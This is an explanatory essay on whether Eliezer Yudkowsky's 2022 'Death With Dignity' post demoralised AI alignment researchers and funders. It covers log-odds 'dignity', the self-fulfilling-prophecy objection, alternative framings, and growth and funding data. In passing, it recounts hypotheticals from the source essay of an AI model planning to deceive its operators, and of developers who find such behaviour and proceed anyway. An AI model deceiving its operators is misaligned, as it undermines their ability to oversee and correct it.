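# Did "Death With Dignity" Discourage Work on AI Alignment? The Defeatism and Self-Fulfilling-Prophecy Objection

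## What did "Death With Dignity" say, and was it meant seriously?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first people to work on the problem, and he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches it. On 1 April 2022 he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on an online forum that many alignment researchers read. The essay said that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, that advanced AI would then kill everyone, and that people who cared should help humanity "die with dignity". Critics replied that such a statement from someone in his position would demoralise researchers and put off newcomers and funders. The forecast would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people's reactions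 to it would make failure more likely. Most of these critics accepted the forecast for the sake of argument and objected to how he announced it.

The field he was addressing was small. A count made later in 2022 found about 300 full-time technical researchers worldwide, with a range of roughly 100 to 560, and about 100 more people in governance, strategy and other non-technical work. Several other estimates from that year put the technical side at 100 to 200. MIRI had around ten of the 300, DeepMind and OpenAI had about twenty each, and some eighty were independent researchers, students or members of training programmes. Many of the organisations were only a year or two old. Companies paid for some of the work and donors paid for some of the rest. Many of those donors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In a field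 that small, one founder's pessimism mattered. One reader of the essay commented that if MIRI thought this was the most likely outcome, that was reason enough to think so too.

### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky began with the state of alignment research. MIRI had not solved alignment and knew it. He thought the proposals of Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, were far too complicated to work before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroyed the world. Chris Olah studied what goes on inside neural networks, and Yudkowsky expected this work to produce, at most, a speculative warning that some model might be planning to deceive its operators.

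He then imagined the warning reaching managers, who would ask what to do about it. Nobody could tell them, because spotting a dangerous plan does not show anyone how to build a system without one. The managers would carry on, since the evidence was uncertain and competitors were close behind. Even if DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Yudkowsky asserted most of this without argument and left his detailed reasons to a later essay.

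"Death With Dignity" proposed a way of staying motivated. People find it hard to keep working when doubling the chance of survival only takes it, as Yudkowsky put it, "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they instead feel successful when they help humanity fail less badly than it otherwise would, which anyone could do even if nobody could count on saving the world. In his view, if the managers of the fatal project hear a warning and override it for understandable reasons, that is a more dignified end than one in which nobody tried to produce a warning. He judged MIRI's record the same way. Before MIRI made a serious attempt, nobody knew whether one would be enough, and he thought it would have been much sadder never to find out.

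He also kept a small hope that he might be wrong about the problem in some way that made it easier. People could take advantage of such an error only if they had already done a good deal of careful work, so the same effort that earns dignity also prepares for a surprise. But he told readers not to count on this. He wrote that errors in a hard engineering problem seldom help, and that being badly wrong about rocketry, for example, usually makes the rocket explode sooner.

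### Dignity points and log odds

Yudkowsky proposed, half in jest, measuring dignity in bits of log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With a base-2 logarithm, each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. He gave no starting probability beyond his "0%", so the figures below are illustrations.

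| Chance of survival | Odds before and after | Gain in log odds | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1:999 to 1:499 | about 1 bit | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | about 1 bit | 1 percentage point |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1 bit | 16.7 percentage points |

A graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky believed that humanity was far down on the left, where even excellent work hardly changes the probability. Measuring the same work in bits of log odds shows its full effect. Bits also add up, so ten gains of one bit each would raise a 0.1% chance to about 50%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough dignity would amount to survival, but again advised against expecting it.

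The unit is attractive partly because people who disagree about the danger can still agree about the value of a project. A commenter who rejected most of Yudkowsky's factual claims gave an example. Suppose a research breakthrough cuts an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The first change is ten times as large in percentage points, but each is a gain of slightly more than one bit.

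Another commenter pointed out that maximising expected dignity, measured in log odds, could mean choosing a lower chance of survival. Suppose one option gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second option is better for survival, because its average is 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so a person who maximised expected dignity would choose the first. Yudkowsky answered that log odds were a guide for the short term, like a gambler's habit of staking only a fraction of the bankroll when more bets are to come. Over the long term, he said, the aim is to maximise the absolute probability of survival.

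Under the corrected definition, an act earns no points unless it improves humanity's chances of survival, so surrendering gracefully would not count as dignified.

### Did he tell people to stop?

Defeatism here means giving up because one expects to fail, as opposed to expecting to fail and carrying on. In the first of the imagined questions that make up the essay's second half, Yudkowsky asked whether dying with dignity means accepting the certainty of death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He replied, "Don't be ridiculous," and asked how that would increase the log odds of survival. He added that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. In the later answers he argued against betting on wishful schemes and against lying to keep people calm.

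So the instruction was to keep working, but other parts of the essay undercut it. In the summary at the top, which most readers see first, Yudkowsky called survival unattainable and proposed moving the community's efforts to a different goal. In the same answer where he told others to fight on, he said that he was taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard, now". He said he had worked hardest when survival seemed to him about 50% likely, had knowingly burned himself out to some degree, and could now be kinder to himself.

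That explanation fits badly with the unit he had just introduced. Measured in dignity, a bit gained at 0.1% counts as much as a bit gained at 50%. He was pacing himself by absolute probability, which effort at the bottom of the curve barely raises, while advising discouraged readers to put that measure aside. This is reasonable for a tired person, but a reader who gave more weight to the summary and his example than to his explicit advice could conclude that easing off was the sensible response.

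### The April Fools question

The publication date, 1 April, gave readers another reason to doubt that the essay was serious. In the last group of questions, an imagined reader notices the date and asks whether it is all a joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the questioner asks which version of the world to believe in, he replies that one decides by working out what is true and letting nothing else count. He had introduced the exchange as an easy line of retreat for people who might take the news badly. It let readers treat the essay as a joke if they wanted to, but a close reader would see that he was not withdrawing it.

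One commenter objected that if Yudkowsky believed things were desperate, this answer was a lie, in an essay that condemned lying. Yudkowsky replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that a man who says he is a teapot deceives nobody when everyone knows he is not. The commenter asked what everyone was supposed to know in this case. The question was a good one, because other readers were still saying in the comments that they could not tell whether he was serious.

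Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, cleared up most of the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, both endorsed. He wrote that the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The title was a joke because neither a high estimate of the danger nor a mental trick for staying motivated is a strategy. The "0%" was loose talk, as was usual in Yudkowsky's writing. Bensinger did not give Yudkowsky's actual estimate of the chance of success, but said elsewhere in the discussion that he would be shocked if it were as low as one in a billion.

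He then went through what the supposed strategy might mean for MIRI. He confirmed that a plurality of its research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought success very unlikely and would plan accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, would refuse to become more hopeful if the evidence improved, or required its researchers to share the pessimism or to think in terms of dignity.

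The pessimism predated the essay. According to the *Financial Times*, Soares in 2014 put the chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. He became more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, but later changed his mind again. Bensinger guessed that the essay appeared when it did because Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually become more pessimistic and less sure which concrete actions would help. He thought they had also come to believe that success was more likely if the wider community talked more candidly.

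Bensinger also denied that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%, citing a survey he had run in May 2021. He had sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, 17 of them at MIRI, and 44 replied. The five who identified themselves as MIRI staff answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% on the question he cited.

The five figures are estimates of the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Extinction would count, but so would a future in which people survived and lost most of what they might have had. One respondent who answered 96% added that the figure might drop to 85% if the question left out disasters that developers had simply not cared to prevent.

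Three of the five saw at least a 30% chance of avoiding that kind of loss, so MIRI's researchers were not unanimous, but the survey can't establish what the typical MIRI researcher thought. The five were a very small, self-selected sample, and Bensinger pointed out that either the optimists or the pessimists among their colleagues may have stayed silent. The survey was also almost a year old when the essay appeared, although he did not think views had changed much. All five put the risk well above the 30% median for all respondents.

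### Earlier uses of the phrase

The strongest evidence that Yudkowsky meant "Death With Dignity" seriously is that he had been using the phrase for months before the post appeared on April Fools' Day. In September 2021 he held an online chat with anonymous guests, and MIRI published the transcript that November. When one guest asked how he would redirect the field's researchers if he could, he said that he did not know, that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that the best course was to prepare for an unforeseen "miracle". In practice, he said, this probably meant "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the course of events he thought most likely.

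Another guest asked what that would look like. Yudkowsky suggested that AI companies might stop publishing their research, or that the leading ones might coordinate instead of racing, though he was unsure whether anyone could make this happen and thought it useless without technical progress. He also wanted a team of trusted people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret, because it would take such a team to make use of any lucky discovery. Dignity here meant practical preparation and had little of the funereal tone it took on in April.

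The phrase recurred in the discussions that MIRI published over the following months. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects examples from Yudkowsky's exchanges with several other researchers, in which he used dignity as a scale of competence. On this scale, developers who see an AI plotting against them, recognise the danger and back off would be dying with an unrealistic amount of dignity. Developers who test for bad behaviour, find it and proceed anyway have much less, and those who never thought of testing have less still.

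The objection was also older than the essay. In a preface to the September chat, which MIRI published with the transcript, Yudkowsky relayed a reminder from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, that pessimism about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. Yudkowsky replied that he thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that even a year's delay was worth having.

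## How could announcing doom lower the odds, and does honesty answer the charge?

The objection is that predicting doom discourages people from helping to prevent it. A researcher, student or donor reads that humanity will almost certainly fail and concludes that nothing they contribute is likely to matter. Some work less hard, some leave and some never join. The field then has fewer people and less money, both for research and for persuading AI companies, governments and the public that the danger is real, which lowers the chance of survival.

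### From a forecast to lower odds

A reader who comes to think survival is unlikely can lose interest in alignment work without making any mistake. If *p* is the chance of survival, a small gain in log odds raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.02 when *p* is 2%. Research that adds the same small amount to the log odds therefore raises the chance of survival roughly thirteen times as much at 50% as at 2%. Someone who moves from 50% to 2% on Yudkowsky's authority has good reason to ask whether their time would do more good elsewhere. The stakes may be high enough that alignment work would still do the most good, but few people choose their work by multiplying the stakes by the change in probability.

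Yudkowsky knew that long odds discourage people. In an earlier Facebook post, he complained that most people seem to need something like a 70% chance of success to carry a project through bad times. He thought this was poor decision theory but an accurate description of how people behave in groups, and he asked whether anyone had found a remedy other than bad reasoning or exceptional charisma. "Death With Dignity" includes a small example of the effect, in which imagined managers decide to ignore the warning about their AI partly because they reason that nobody can do anything if the gloomy prophecies are true.

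Three weeks after the essay appeared, an optimist about alignment argued in *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* (2022) that people stop responding to a forecast if it is too bleak. People hear about more crises than they can attend to, so they ignore any that seem unlikely, minor or hopeless. On this argument, they will act on AI only if they put P(doom), their probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, above about 5% if nobody acts and below about 95% if people do.

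This is a plausible guess about attention, although the optimist offered no data for either number. It doesn't work as a rule for deciding what is worth doing, because the value of acting depends on how much it lowers P(doom). A project that cut P(doom) from 99% to 96% would quadruple the chance of survival and still fail the test. One commenter put the chance of avoiding doom at 15%, "action or no action", which passes the test but gives nobody a reason to act. The optimist's own closing argument was that raising the chance of a flourishing future by a fraction of a percentage point would be worth trillions of lives. That argument applies equally whether P(doom) is 99% or 50%.

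The optimist asked pessimists to be truthful and not exaggerate, and was "not sure what to say" to a person who sincerely put P(doom) above 95% whatever people did. Yudkowsky appears to have been such a person, so the argument has little force against his actual beliefs. It has more force against his "0%", which Bensinger described as loose talk. Rounding a small chance down to none is the kind of exaggeration the optimist wanted pessimists to avoid.

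A reply to *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* made the best case that pessimism helps, arguing that persuading researchers that an approach is hopeless frees them to work on a better one. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of a field's 100 researchers are working on useless approaches and 10 on useful ones. Because of a grim forecast, a fifth of each group leaves the field, and 5 of the 72 people still working on useless approaches switch to useful ones. The field has shrunk by a fifth, and the number of people doing useful work has risen from 10 to 13.

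The same commenter listed ways this can go wrong: the critic may be overconfident that an approach is hopeless, people may discard ideas that are wrong but useful, and a few researchers may get discouraged and quit. How many approaches the field should drop depends on how hard the problem is. Trying many things at once could work if the problem is five times harder than one might hope, but if it is 100,000 times harder, researchers must concentrate on the few directions that might succeed. The optimist accepted much of this and concluded that the field needed both breadth and precision.

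The difficulty in Yudkowsky's case is that people need better work to switch to. The September before he published "Death With Dignity", he had said that he did not know how he would redirect the field's researchers. A commenter on the post reported that some people felt "hung out to dry" because they understood that he thought most approaches would fail, but not what he wanted them to do about it.

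### A false forecast that comes true, and a true one that does harm

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named and defined the self-fulfilling prophecy in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It starts as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. His main example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour that it is insolvent makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. Merton also mentions a student who is so sure he will fail an examination that he worries instead of studying, and fails.

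Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, refined the definition by requiring that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Merton's bank meets this test if it would have stayed open had its depositors trusted it. If the bank had already been insolvent, their trust would not have made it solvent, and the rumour would simply have been true. Biggs added that at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief only reflected the facts, when it helped to create them.

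By this standard, Yudkowsky's forecast would be self-fulfilling only if humanity had a good chance of survival and lost it because people believed him. Most of his critics could not claim this without contradicting themselves, since they granted that the situation was as bad as he thought. They could make the weaker charge that a true forecast made a bad situation slightly worse. Similarly, a rumour about a bank that really is insolvent may leave depositors with less money than an orderly closure would.

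Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the stronger charge in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief can be self-fulfilling only if it is false, because if doom were inevitable, nothing anyone said could make it more likely. He argued separately that it is false, saying that pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument about AI systems seeking power for proof. The harm he described was to outreach. He thought some of the least sensible voices had come to dominate public discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language and extreme demands had provoked a backlash that left the issue polarised.

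Some invented numbers show how much more the strong charge requires than the weak one.

| Chance of survival before | Effect of the announcement on the odds | Chance afterwards | Loss in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% cut | 1.9% | 0.07 bits |
| 50% | 5% cut | 48.7% | 0.07 bits |
| 50% | 98% cut | 2% | 5.6 bits |

If the chance started at 50%, a forecast of 2% would have to divide the odds by 49 to make itself true. That equals about 76 successive cuts of 5%, and it is hard to believe that one essay on a specialist forum could lower the odds that much. A single 5% cut is much easier to imagine in a field of a few hundred people.

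The weak charge also holds even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that things given a 2% chance happen 2% of the time. If the announcement lowered the chance of survival from 2% to 1.9%, a careful forecaster would allow for that and say 1.9%. The forecast would be right, but publishing it would still have lowered the log odds of survival by 0.07 bits. Yudkowsky measured dignity in those log odds, so he would have lost dignity by his own definition. A tenth of a percentage point is a small change, but across eight billion people it is about eight million lives in expectation. Candour would cancel the loss if it also raised the odds by a little over 5% in relative terms, for example by directing research better.

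Merton also noted in passing the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Anyone who issues a warning hopes for this, and a forecast of doom that drew enough capable people into alignment work would raise the odds of survival.

### Yudkowsky's defence of plain speaking

Yudkowsky defended himself mainly against the suggestion that he should have been more hopeful than the evidence allowed. One of his imagined questioners has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, because if it fails everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky replied that people never stop at one such assumption. They assume away each unwelcome fact on the same grounds, and soon they are planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. Three independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance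 of being true have only a 0.8% chance of all being true. He added that desperate schemes usually do harm and take resources from people who are working on the problem as it is. He also argued that if an unexpected opportunity arose, only people who had kept an accurate picture of the situation would be ready to use it.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, compares three ways to keep going when the odds are poor. People could try to change their psychology, which is ideal but rarely works. They could decide that success is likely after all, but beliefs are connected, so one false belief produces others and leads to bad decisions. Or they could change their goal to dignity, as Yudkowsky proposed. According to the summary, he chose this goal because he expected it to distort people's judgement less than false hope would.

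Yudkowsky also considered a questioner's suggestion to lie and tell everyone that things are fine, which would keep people calm and bring in resources from hopeful supporters. He answered that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with each other. If a real opportunity appeared, they would need others to believe them quickly, but their lies would have given people good reason not to. He also thought it foolish to give up one's ethics for a plan that would not save the world anyway.

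The last part of the defence answers the objection that speaking plainly was unwise because "fools may be driven to desperation". Yudkowsky said he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people and that it "hasn't particularly worked". He saw no plans left for panic to disrupt, and he believed that in any world where humanity survived, it did so partly because people had talked about the danger.

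This is the weakest of his answers. Even if things went badly while he held back, his holding back may not have been the cause, and they might have gone worse if he had spoken. The claim that there was nothing left to disrupt also depends on his low opinion of everyone else's work, which many of the people doing that work did not share. More importantly, the question is about reckless people who might do something dangerous, whereas his critics were worried about conscientious people who might do nothing.

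Bensinger made a further argument in reply to a commenter who had described the confusion and concern the essay caused. He wrote that a high P(doom) and a low one are both factual claims about the world, and that an ideal reasoner would examine them with equal care. He was wary of any norm that might make people with alarming views censor themselves more than people with comfortable ones. The commenter replied that he wanted Yudkowsky to explain why he had become so extreme, and was not asking for a stricter standard for pessimists.

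Optimism and pessimism should be judged by the same standard, for their effects as well as their evidence. Another commenter pointed out that telling people alignment is easy may attract researchers, but it also persuades AI developers that they can safely go ahead because somebody else is handling the problem. If that leads to disaster, the reassurance will have helped make itself false, like the self-defeating prophecies Merton described. So a critic who asks what pessimism does to its audience should ask the same about optimism, though the pessimist still has to answer the question.

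Honesty is a strong defence against a demand to hide the forecast. Hiding it would have required Yudkowsky to mislead colleagues and donors about the thing they most wanted his opinion on, and they would have planned their work around a false belief. But the leading critics of "Death With Dignity" did not ask him to conceal what he believed. They wanted him to frame it differently or to tell people how they could help. Some people do suspect that complaints about gloomy language amount to a demand for silence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly".

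### A different frame

The commenter AI_WAIFU rejected the dignity frame, whatever the odds of success. To AI_WAIFU, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and AI_WAIFU did not expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. AI_WAIFU thought the frame would probably lead to "ineffective doomerism" rather than the steady effort Yudkowsky had described, and proposed instead to think carefully, make a plan and get to work.

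One reply compared this with a person who sets out to build a time machine and cannot bear to drop the idea as the evidence turns against it. The reply said that such a person should choose a more achievable project, and that it makes no sense to lie to maintain morale. That would be a good answer to someone who wanted a rosier forecast, but AI_WAIFU had not disputed the forecast or proposed lying about it. A later commenter suggested that Yudkowsky replace "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, expecting this to have a better effect. The change would leave every probability in the essay the same, so a reader can object to the framing while accepting the forecast.

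Jeffrey Ladish, who also worked on AI risk, developed the most detailed alternative in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He took the idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where outs are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. Trying to limit the damage almost always ends in defeat, so the player does better to work out what the outs are and play as if one will come, however unlikely that is. Ladish said his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. He noted that "dying with dignity" makes most people think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, while a player looking for outs is alert and still trying to win.

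He knew that this could encourage the wishful thinking Yudkowsky had warned against. Unlike a card player, someone working on alignment doesn't know which outs exist, so he said that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them, by searching for new research strategies, recruiting exceptional people, or finding policies that would give researchers more time. He also distinguished between assuming that a favourite scheme will work and working on something that any successful plan would need. The second is reasonable even if the rest of the plan is unlikely to work out.

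Readers were not sure that these cautions would be enough. The replies to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* raised several problems:

- A card player can often list the outs, but nobody can list humanity's. People who stake everything on the ones they happen to know may ruin others they have not noticed. One of the unnoticed outs may simply be that the situation is less dire than it looks, in which case ordinary sensible work is better than a gamble.
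- The advice may not scale. A hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to a different out, could easily work at cross purposes.
- Doing great damage is easier than solving alignment, so even a few readers who adopt reckless plans could outweigh many who adopt good ones.
- Dignity may be easier to judge than survival. If two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, a person may still be able to see that one is more dignified, and choose it.

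Ladish thought the shortage of people trying to form good plans was a bigger problem than the supply of dangerous plans. He said people drawn to destructive schemes tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That example is not very reassuring, since the cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. He replied that finding outs was no harder than finding ways to increase dignity, but admitted that he did not currently know of any outs. Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's frame was counterproductive for him, but much less confident that his own frame would suit people in general.

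The point about judging dignity is the best argument for Yudkowsky's frame, because it gives the word a practical use. The other replies show that "outs" has its own dangers, but not that a candid pessimist had to talk about dying. One critic of Ladish's slogan also thought "die with dignity" was a bad slogan and suggested "die fighting with dignity" as a slight improvement.

Yudkowsky had introduced dignity as a way of reframing the problem "especially on an emotional level". He had already chosen words for their effect, so he could hardly accuse critics of dishonesty for saying that other words would work better. A reply to *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* came close to calling such choices dishonest when it warned that adjusting what one says for public relations tends to distort what one thinks, even if one only talks about a subject less. Bensinger largely conceded the critics' point.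 He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and he advised people to try both attitudes and keep whichever helped. He would not recommend the dignity frame to everyone doing good work in the field.

### An invitation to help

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepted the forecast for the sake of argument and asked what people should do next. He thought going home to enjoy the remaining years would be a mistake, because nobody would then be able to use a lucky breakthrough. Gathering resources, acquiring skills and building good institutions help with most goals, so sensible plans look much the same whether or not doom is likely. He wanted the field to train many more researchers even if it had no promising direction to give them yet.

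Turner also objected to dignity as a goal. Suppose your mother is starving behind a vault door that you probably won't get open in time. Turner thought you would find better ideas by looking for plans that get her out than by looking for dignified plans, and that you could do this without forgetting how poor the odds were. He quoted Yudkowsky's earlier warning that people who aim only to maximise their chances easily persuade themselves that they have done so. If Turner is right, aiming for dignity can distort judgement too, and the case for preferring it to false hope is weaker than *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* suggests. Turner limited the claim to people like himself, and a commenter reminded him that someone intent on winning can forget how incomplete their view of the situation is.

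His most useful contribution was a sample message for newcomers. He would first tell them that the situation is very bleak and that any one person is unlikely to save the world. Those who still want to help should master deep learning and the science of intelligence, and practise careful reasoning. They could try the AI Safety Camp training programme or ask whether Chris Olah needs help. A worthy alignment scheme may one day urgently need the expertise they can develop now.

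This advice states the forecast first, so Yudkowsky's arguments against lying, false hope and silence don't apply to it. He might have replied that he could not honestly recommend work he expected to fail, since he thought almost everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems and more recruits might only have meant more of the same. But he also believed that more of the right people would improve the odds, and he could have said so in an appeal to them without softening the forecast. In the September 2021 chat, he had praised Olah for doing work that was at least on the way to something important, and had said of Christiano that "if we had another 10 of him, something might go right". In "Death With Dignity", he lamented that humanity had not set thousands of brilliant young people to work on alignment.

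When the commenter who had spoken of people feeling hung out to dry asked what the field was supposed to do, Bensinger did suggest trying new approaches to alignment, finding ways to understand what goes on inside AI models, resolving the main disagreements among researchers, and building teams that could exploit an unexpected advance. He also encouraged more people to attempt the problem themselves, even if they began as pessimists. But he gave this advice in a reply, in a discussion with more than 500 comments.

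## Did the post put off researchers and funders?

Nobody measured the essay's effect on its readers when it appeared. The remaining evidence is what people said about their own reactions, later figures on the number of researchers and the amount of funding, MIRI's finances, and experiments with other frightening messages.

### What readers reported

The most direct evidence of harm comes from Ladish. In a comment under *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he described talking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant insistence that every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure the problem was real but did not know its size. The researcher was complaining about a long-standing habit of Yudkowsky's, and might have felt much the same if "Death With Dignity" had never appeared. Ladish did not say that the researcher had stopped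 working.

Some readers described distress. One said the essay had brought them to tears and guessed, without data, that 10% to 40% of AI researchers were badly hurt by thinking about such things every day. This reader wanted guidance on coping, which might also make researchers more productive. A climate activist replied that despair had left some people in their own movement unable to act, and that the movement now treated it as a main threat to its work. Training people to deal with despair had reduced burnout, and the movement had found that people did not need optimism to keep going. If alignment researchers are similar, despair could stop committed people from working, but training could help them even without a more cheerful forecast.

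Other commenters said the essay had made them decide to work on alignment. One of them planned four days of study and expected alignment to remain a hobby. Another reader asked how to help other than by doing independent research, and was advised to try recruiting and organising for the field.

These reports can't establish whether the essay did more harm than good. A student who reads it, despairs and goes back to a physics degree has little reason to leave a comment, so the people the critics worried about most are the least likely to appear in the discussion. Readers who decided to work on alignment are easier to find, but becoming a useful researcher usually takes years. Even a complete tally of readers would need weighting, because the field may lose more when one leading researcher works less hard than it gains from several hobbyists.

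### Did the field keep growing?

The field grew considerably after April 2022. The person who had counted about 300 technical researchers and 100 others that year counted again in 2025 and found about 600 technical researchers and 500 others. Some of the increase comes from more thorough counting. The 2025 list included more organisations, and the new method also raised the estimates for earlier years, taking the 2016 figure from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. For many organisations, the number of staff was an informed guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

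These counts are too rough to reveal a modest loss. Suppose the essay kept away 15 people who would otherwise have joined the field in the following year, or 5% of the 2022 total of 300. At 21% a year, the growth rate that best fits the 2025 data, the field would have reached 363 people without this loss and 348 with it. The lower figure is still growth of 16%, and the 2022 count was far too uncertain for anyone to notice a difference of 15 people.

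Applications to training programmes measure interest more directly. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five later cohorts.

| MATS cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
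| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Applications for the summer programme rose by 87% in two years. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants (569 people) had applied before, so the totals overstate the number of newly interested people. The figures also begin two years after the essay, so they can't show whether applications dipped in 2022.

A dip in 2022 would have mattered more than one today. In summer 2022, MATS accepted about a third of its applicants and every mentor who applied, so it had no spare mentor applicants to replace one who was discouraged. By summer 2025 it accepted only 4.3% of applicants, so it could usually replace a person who was discouraged from applying. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay from within MATS, reports that fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers working in the field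 grew only 1.25-fold. A shortage of willing beginners was evidently no longer holding the field back.

The newcomers may also differ from the readers Yudkowsky was addressing. One critic of MATS complained that half of the participants in recent cohorts could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suspected that many had come for well-paid machine-learning jobs. MATS's leadership rejected the claim about participants' knowledge and said their technical ability had risen. If the critic is even partly right, the essay could have discouraged some of the people who cared most about extinction despite the rapid growth.

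### FTX, ChatGPT and the money

Two events in November 2022 make it impossible to attribute the field's later growth, or any slowdown, to the essay, because both would have affected the field's size whatever Yudkowsky had written. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable Future Fund closed, which would have made the field smaller. The fund had started only that February but had quickly become a source of money for AI safety. Also in November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which would have made the field larger by bringing AI and its dangers to the attention of far more people than had ever read an alignment forum.

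Only seven months separate the essay from these events, and the Future Fund was making grants for part of that time. To isolate the essay's effect, a researcher would need a similar field that went through the same boom and bankruptcy without a founder announcing doom, and no such field exists.

The funding figures have the same problem. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* records that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's main philanthropic funders, spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $13 million in its first funding round of 2023 alone. Field-wide annual totals are harder to interpret because large donors often make grants that cover several years. In 2021, Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, gave one university centre $11 million for the next five years.

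Funding later grew, and more of it came from other sources. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and counts a record 24 new organisations in 2024. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). These figures rule out a general retreat by funders. They are much weaker evidence about the donors most likely to have read the essay, since governments that set up AI safety institutes after ChatGPT were probably not following Yudkowsky's posts.

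### MIRI's finances

If the essay drove donors away, MIRI was the organisation most likely to lose money. Between 2019 and 2023, MIRI's annual spending was highest in 2020, at $7.7 million, and lowest in 2022, the year of the essay, at $5.4 million. But MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its leaders had lost confidence in that research, which helps to explain both the lower spending and the essay's pessimism.

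MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. It explained that large donations in 2020 and 2021 and reduced research plans had left it with enough money. It intended to hold one in 2024, but a good year on the stock market helped bring its projected year-end reserves to $16 million, enough for just over two years of spending, so it dropped the idea. The explanation fits the figures, but without a fundraiser MIRI did not test its donors' enthusiasm in the period when the essay was most likely to have affected it. At the end of 2024, MIRI still did not know how many of the people who had paid for its alignment research would support the public campaigning that had replaced most of it.

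The test came in December 2025, when MIRI (2025) set out to raise $6 million. Donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. The $3.4 million total was 43% short of the target, but MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls it the organisation's strongest fundraising result ever. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the $1.8 million. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices had reduced giving by some of its traditional supporters.

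Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together they gave almost four times as much as the whole fundraiser raised. MIRI has long depended on a few large donors, so its income is a poor guide to how donors in general responded to its message. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz also funded, and $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

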